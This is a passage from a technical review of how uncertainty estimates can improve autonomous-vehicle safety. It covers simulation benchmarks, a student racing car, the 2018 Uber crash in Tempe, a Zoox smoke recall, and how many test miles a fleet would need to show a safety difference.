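| Advice for one step at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for five steps at a time | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| The same, available for more of the training | 64.2% | 47.1% |

In the last row, advice was available for 75% of the training steps, compared with 50% in the two rows above it. All three versions with advice used the same uncertainty signals, but only one beat the car that received no advice. The timing and amount of advice therefore mattered at least as much as the signals. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test five-step advice given at random moments, a comparison that would show whether uncertainty was needed. The improvements of five to seven percentage points are also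 about as large as the spread between repeated runs.

One further test did use uncertainty during driving. The car stopped whenever its uncertainty exceeded a level that only 10% of validation cases reached, and success in dense traffic rose from 73.5% to 76%. But this rule used only the aleatoric estimate, so the result does not support using epistemic uncertainty during driving.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt et al., 2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to create difficult traffic. One network drives all the cars in a simulation, and MC dropout with five passes estimates the network's uncertainty for each car. Half the cars try to reach their goals. The others get an extra reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, so they keep finding situations that the network has not yet learned to handle.

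Uncertainty was a good indicator of difficulty. In a test on 10,000 recorded road layouts from Waymo, cars failed in 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth of cases, compared with 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth. Failure meant crashing, leaving the road or not finishing. A warning triggered in the most uncertain tenth of cases would be false about 85% of the time, which is acceptable for choosing training scenes but not for emergency braking.

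Training against these disruptive neighbours raised the share of successful runs from 99.29% to 99.41% on the Waymo layouts. The share rose more on datasets the network had not been trained on, from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. Adding dropout without the disruptive neighbours lowered the Waymo result to 98.50%, so the gain came from training against the neighbours and not from dropout itself.

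The effect on collisions was much less favourable. The collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25% on the Waymo layouts and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on the other two datasets. The collision rates are also hard to reconcile with the success rates, because Marvi and colleagues count a run as successful only if the car reaches its goal without a collision, yet they report 99.12% success and a 9.53% collision rate on nuPlan. The clearest benefit was that more cars reached their goals on unfamiliar data.

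### Vehicles that the sensors cannot see

Disagreement can also be low in a situation that calls for caution. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained a network to drive on a simulated highway with some surrounding vehicles randomly hidden. A teacher that could see every vehicle guided the network during training. Five small networks predicted what the car would observe next, and the more they disagreed, the more closely the car imitated the teacher.

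When half the vehicles were hidden at each step, this guidance fell almost to its minimum after about 2,800 of the 50,000 training steps, although it should have stayed strong. The data recorded a hidden vehicle as a row of zeros, both in the observations and in the values that the five networks had to predict. The networks quickly learned to predict zeros, so their predictions agreed. Haklidir calls this observability blindness.

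The same thing could happen on a street where a parked van hides a child. If five networks predict the next camera image, they can all correctly predict another view of the van, and their disagreement will be close to zero. Uncertainty about what is behind this van is aleatoric, so a planner that slows down only when its networks disagree lacks part of the information it needs.

A simpler schedule, which steadily reduced the teacher's influence, also earned higher rewards than the ensemble. With half the vehicles hidden, it averaged 116.5, compared with 89.2 for guidance based on ensemble disagreement and 105.6 for constant guidance. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the results vary a great deal. Two runs of the ensemble method with the same settings and random seed scored 98.8 and 134.0. The rewards combine speed, lane keeping and collisions, so they don't measure safety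 directly.

Haklidir proposes training the five networks to predict the positions of all vehicles, including hidden ones, using position data from the simulator. Their predictions of what is behind the van might then differ, but Haklidir has not tested this.

### Uncertain road surfaces on NAVSIM

NAVSIM is a benchmark between recorded data and a full simulator. It scores a planned path on recorded real scenes, for example by checking for collisions and for driving off the road, but the other road users do not react to the car. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, use it to test a camera-only planner with a map of where the car can safely drive. For each point on the map, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every class score. Averaging over random draws from these distributions gives a probability $p$ that the point is drivable. If $H$ is the entropy of $p$ in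 bits, the safety score is

$$S = p\,(1 - H) + 0.5\,H$$

A point with $p = 0.99$ scores 0.95, while one with $p = 0.9$ scores only 0.71. The planner rates each candidate path by its lowest-scoring point and favours paths with higher ratings. Since $H$ depends only on $p$, the formula never reverses the order of two points. It penalises doubtful points more heavily, which is a form of caution.

Ryu and colleagues tested the parts separately on difficult and safety-critical scenes. Their lane rule is a training penalty that keeps the car near the centre of its lane unless the expert driver left it.

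| Planner | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Camera network without a drivability map | 59.7 |
| With the map | 66.6 |
| With the map and the lane rule | 67.8 |
| With the map and uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With all three | 69.7 |

Accounting for uncertainty added 2.6 points without the lane rule and 2.0 with it, while the map added 6.9. The uncertainty-aware map mostly helped the car stay on the road. Compared with the network that had no map, it raised the drivable-area score from 73.4 to 84.6, but the collision-avoidance score only from 95.6 to 95.8. The full planner scored 97.4 on collision avoidance.

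This is unusually clear evidence that an uncertainty estimate can improve a plan. But the estimate covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so an unfamiliar road surface could still receive a confident score. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty from the model itself for future work.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

None of these experiments fully distinguishes a car that recognises an unfamiliar scene from one that is cautious everywhere. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a newer CARLA benchmark, could do so. It has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains something absent from the standard CARLA scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road blocked by hay bales. A generally cautious car would slow down on both routes, while a car that responds to epistemic uncertainty should slow down mainly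 on the unfamiliar one.

The success rate of seven learned driving systems was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the matching familiar ones. The rate fell only 1.8% for a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state, so the routes were solvable. The learned systems usually kept following the lane when they should have stopped or waited. One detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed. The four best systems, including one with lidar, all drove into a wall printed with a picture of a road.

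Gerstenecker and colleagues present none of the seven as an uncertainty method, so these failures do not show that ensembles or Bayesian networks would do badly. In later work on Fail2Drive, *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a verifier that accepts or rejects planned actions, and *BLUE* (2026) tests a driving system with a language model. There appears to be no published test of a Bayesian network or a deep ensemble on the benchmark.

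Such a test would be harder to pass than the one with a single obstacle 40 metres ahead. Some of the routes contain unusual but harmless objects, such as traffic cones in a neighbouring lane or a crowd on the pavement, and the car should drive past them normally. *AutoAgent0* also counts a car that stands still until the time limit as a failure.

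## What evidence is there from real vehicles?

Evidence from real vehicles is weaker than evidence from simulation because real cars provide far fewer failures to study, whereas engineers can crash a simulated car hundreds of times to test a stopping rule. Experiments with small robots and a student racing car show that an uncertainty estimate can influence how a moving vehicle behaves. But the racing-car test measured no crashes, and its results favoured an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The evidence from city streets consists of a crash investigation, recalls and fleet mileage, which show how automated cars fail but not how much safer an epistemic uncertainty estimate would make them.

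### Small robots

A robot that learns to avoid collisions by trial and error will have some collisions during training. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to keep those collisions at low speed. Their networks estimate the probability of a collision from raw sensor input such as camera images, and use dropout and bootstrapping (training on resampled data, as in bagging) to estimate how uncertain that probability is. The robot moves cautiously until it gains confidence. Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a real quadcopter and radio-controlled car, and report that it effectively minimised dangerous collisions during training.

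This is evidence that acting on uncertainty can reduce harm during training. But a city car cannot learn about pedestrians the way a toy car learns about walls, by bumping into them at low speed and trying again. Developers of city cars mainly need to know how the finished system behaves in places it has not trained on.

### A racing car that slows down when unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* tested a full-size vehicle, the Oxford Brookes University entry in a student competition for driverless racing cars. Coloured cones mark the track. The car's software locates the cones with a camera and lidar, plans a path between them, and requests a speed and steering angle. A separate classifier uses the camera image to predict whether the road ahead is straight or has an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. When the prediction is uncertain, the software lowers the requested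 speed. The classifier does not affect the steering.

The researchers compared three classifiers, trained and validated on 735 images from Silverstone and other test tracks (147 of them for validation) and tested on 184. The first was a conventional convolutional network, and the second was a Bayesian neural network that uses a fast form of the Laplace approximation. The third, a random-set network, can assign belief to groups of classes as well as single ones. For example, it might assign 0.5 to "hard left", 0.4 to "medium or hard left" and 0.1 to "any of the seven classes". The probability of a hard left then lies between 0.5 and 1. Dividing each group's share equally among its members gives a single figure of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.014, or about 0.71.

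| Classifier | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, only straight, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian network | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| Random-set network | 75.5% | 87.5% |

The Bayesian network was the least accurate at distinguishing all seven classes, although it slightly outperformed the conventional network when the researchers merged the turns. The random-set network correctly classified 14 more of the 184 test images than the conventional network, which could be partly due to chance, and 35 more than the Bayesian network, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers tested only one kind of Bayesian network on one small dataset, and they did not include MC dropout or a deep ensemble. Some of them had also helped to develop random-set networks.

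*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* also tested the classifiers on 268 ambiguous images with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing junctions. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these than on ordinary images. The paper calls the network's calibration superior, but supports this with plots of entropy rather than a calibration error.

Only the random-set network controlled the car's speed. The rule has five steps:

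| Entropy of the prediction | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | As requested |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

These thresholds are very high. The maximum entropy for seven classes is 2.81 bits, and an even split between four of them has an entropy of 2 bits. A car could therefore continue at full speed while its classifier gave equal probability to a straight road, an easy left, a hard left and a hard right. (The paper gives one entropy in nats, but the maximum in nats is 1.95, so the thresholds only make sense in bits.) When the network misclassified a hard right as an easy left, its average entropy was 2.31, which would have reduced the speed by only 20%.

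On an ordinary lap, the car kept close to the requested speed for about 35 seconds, then slowed for tighter or more ambiguous sections and sometimes nearly stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much longer and often nearly stopped. The uncertainty estimate therefore worked in real time on a moving car and responded to strange layouts.

It is unclear whether the rule made the car safer, because the researchers did not report how often the car left the track or hit a cone, and they did not compare laps with and without the rule. Michelmore and colleagues did compare simulated runs with and without their stopping rule. The car also nearly stopped at times on the ordinary track, which suggests that its rule would be disruptive in traffic. Because the rule used total entropy, it may have responded to ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones.

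Its thresholds were also fixed in advance. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, propose learning the threshold together with the driving policy. When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, a conventional controller or a human takes over. Their driving tests were all in simulation.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before impact, so the crash shows in unusual detail how uncertainty about an object's class can affect a real driving system.

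Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict the object's path. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane. It also used the object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed. It treated "other" objects as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

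| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
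| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system's design did not consider people who cross outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the system was designed to apply. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

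### Would an uncertainty estimate have helped?

Even without a Bayesian network, the system had one sign of uncertainty, since the object's class changed repeatedly for four seconds. It also had a label, "other", for objects it could not identify, but it responded to that label with less caution. A better estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not have helped if the software had converted it into the same label.

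Passing on class probabilities might not have helped either. Suppose perception had given the woman a probability of 0.4 of being a vehicle, 0.3 of being a bicycle and 0.3 of being something else. The system would predict a path along the left lane for the first two classes and no movement for the third, so the combined forecast would still give no chance of her crossing into the car's lane. In the intersection example by McAllister and colleagues, passing on the probability helped because one of the possibilities did lead to a turn.

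Tracking history would have been more useful. The road dimensions in the NTSB report imply that she walked about nine metres between the first detection and the impact, at roughly 1.6 metres per second. A straight-line forecast of her movement would have put her in front of the car, however the system classified her.

A warning would also have had to come early enough. Uber's system could brake at up to $a = 7$ m/s², and it could increase its braking by at most $j = 5$ m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took $t = 1.4$ seconds. From a speed $v$ of 20 metres per second (45 mph), the stopping distance is

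$$\underbrace{vt - \frac{jt^3}{6}}_{\text{while braking builds up}} + \underbrace{\frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a}}_{\text{at full braking}} \approx 26 + 16 = 42 \text{ metres}$$

The classes began alternating rapidly 3.8 seconds before the crash. The car was still about 42 metres from the point of impact 2.2 seconds before the crash, so an automatic response to the changing classes could have stopped it in time.

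Alerting the operator would have left less margin. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the same operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert and take control about 19 minutes earlier. At the braking rate the Tempe police calculated for the car on that road, stopping by hand would have taken about 22 metres, or the last 1.2 seconds before impact. If the operator again took three seconds, the alert would have had to sound at least 4.2 seconds before impact. The object's classification had barely started to change by then, so a system that waited for several changes would have alerted the operator too late.

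An earlier warning usually means more false alarms. The NTSB timeline follows only one object, so it does not show how often the system reclassified harmless ones. Unnecessary braking has its own risks. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

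After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times faster, and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

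This is the closest thing to a test of what would have prevented the crash, but Uber ran it and developed the software knowing what had happened. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much each contributed. None of the technical changes listed in the NTSB report added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Such an estimate might have made the car slow down, but only if Uber had also changed how the planner responded to unidentified objects.

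The NTSB also found faults outside the software. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention, and had an inadequate safety culture.

### Smoke and unrecognised objects

Robotaxi software still handles some situations badly. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect such smoke and could obstruct emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A week earlier, the top US road-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

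According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox developed a software update that improves detection of heavy smoke, and took interim measures to keep its cars away from active fires. Zoox reported that it had experienced no other event of this kind. The recall notice, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), treats the problem as a software fault.

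A smoke detector detects a hazard engineers already know about, while epistemic uncertainty might also help with hazards nobody has listed. But smoke can raise aleatoric uncertainty, as fog does, as well as epistemic uncertainty if fire scenes are rare in the training data. Zoox could investigate whether epistemic uncertainty gives a useful warning by running its recordings from 20 June through an ensemble trained only on earlier data. If disagreement between the ensemble's models rose before the car reached the fire but stayed low in ordinary fog, that would support using it as a warning, though a single event could not establish how reliable the warning was.

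According to TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), Amazon has applied for a patent on a method intended to make a driving system signal when it encounters something on the road that it has not seen before. The application shows commercial interest in the problem, but it is not evidence that the method works or that Amazon's Zoox cars use it.

### What a fleet's safety record can show

Waymo has done far more driving without a human at the wheel than any of the experiments above involved. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that the company's safety data show its system is already making roads safer where it operates. The post also explains why that record would be hard to credit to any one component.

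Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which fail in different conditions, with detailed maps that help when visibility is poor. A separate safety system checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a dangerous one. Away from the road, another program checks for bad driving in millions of miles of real traffic each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation.

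Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path once every 10 million miles and the safety check blocks 90% of these paths. The fleet then has one crash from this cause every 100 million miles. Adding an uncertainty estimate might halve the number of dangerous proposals, which would reduce the rate to one crash per 200 million miles. Improving the safety check to block 95% of dangerous paths would have the same effect, so the fleet's crash rate alone could not show which change had caused the improvement.

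Crash rates also depend on where and when the cars drive. A fleet that avoids snow and unfamiliar roads encounters fewer situations that its networks haven't learned to handle. Its crash rate may be low because the company sensibly chose suitable streets, so the rate is little evidence of how the networks would behave elsewhere. The software also changes over time, so the total mileage combines the records of different systems.

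### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very large fleet takes a long time to produce clear evidence about them. In 2013, the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below 1.09, this probability must be at most 5% for a fleet that is exactly as dangerous as the average:

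$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet with the national average death rate would have an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. Zero deaths over that distance would therefore show only that the fleet's rate is probably below 1.5 per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the distance needed to show a below-average rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate also includes rural highways, old cars and drunk drivers, so a robotaxi on city streets could have a lower rate without being safer than a sober human on the same streets.

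That calculation tests a whole fleet against a fixed number. Measuring the benefit of an uncertainty estimate requires two fleets that are identical except for the estimate, driving in the same places at the same times. If their event rates are $\lambda_1$ without it and $\lambda_2$ with it, each fleet must drive about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

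miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates for crashes and takeovers below are invented for illustration.

| Event | Rate without the estimate | Miles per fleet to detect a 10% reduction | Miles per fleet to detect a 50% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 137 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Crash | 1 per million miles | 1.5 billion | 47 million |
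| Takeover by a safety driver | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1.5 million | 47,000 |

A trial that compares deaths is impractical. One that compares crashes could work for a large operator if the uncertainty estimate halved the crash rate, but not if it prevented only one crash in ten. Epistemic uncertainty matters mainly in unusual situations, so a small effect on the overall rate is plausible even if the estimate is very useful there. Researchers could reduce the mileage needed by testing where such situations are common, such as at roadworks or in a newly opened service area.

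### Takeovers as a substitute for crashes

Studying takeovers requires much less mileage because they are more common. Takeovers also let engineers test the uncertainty estimate without it influencing the car. Engineers record drives with a safety driver, compute the uncertainty afterwards, and check whether it rose in the seconds before each takeover.

Takeovers are still so rare that most warnings are false, as with alarms about unfamiliar camera frames. A driver who averages 20 mph and takes over once every 1,000 miles does so once every 50 hours, but a warning that sounds in 1% of four-second intervals sounds about every seven minutes. The car could slow down slightly at each warning, but a person who had to respond that often would before long start to ignore them.

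Takeovers are also an imperfect record of danger. A driver may take over because the car is too slow, or may miss a hazard altogether. In Tempe, the operator began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. In most takeovers, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't intervened. Simulating the next few seconds from the recorded data could help, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users reacted.

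In a live comparison of two fleets, takeover rates could be a misleading measure of safety. A car designed to request help when its uncertainty is high will have more takeovers, even if it crashes less often. A fair trial would count requested takeovers separately from unrequested ones. It would also have to record unnecessary stops, since a car could avoid many collisions by staying still.

### Uncertainty in a safety case

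Because mileage accumulates slowly, developers need other evidence that a system is safe before they release it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) argues that demonstrating safety requires methods for handling novel and uncertain situations throughout a system's life, including ways to detect out-of-distribution data.

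If a developer claims in a safety case that a car slows down when it encounters an unfamiliar object, a benchmark AUROC would be weak support. The developer would have to show how often the uncertainty estimate rises for objects the network was not trained on, how early it rises, and whether the planner then slows the car enough. The Tempe crash shows why the planner's response needs its own test. Uber's software marked the woman as an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, but the car kept driving at 45 mph.

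The claim would also need a limit on false alarms, which were far too common in the MUAD tests of unknown objects. A developer could not rely on such a detector alone, but might use it alongside lidar, which can detect an object in the lane without identifying it. The safety case would then need evidence that the two do not tend to fail in the same scenes. Heavy smoke, for example, can degrade both a camera image and a lidar scan.
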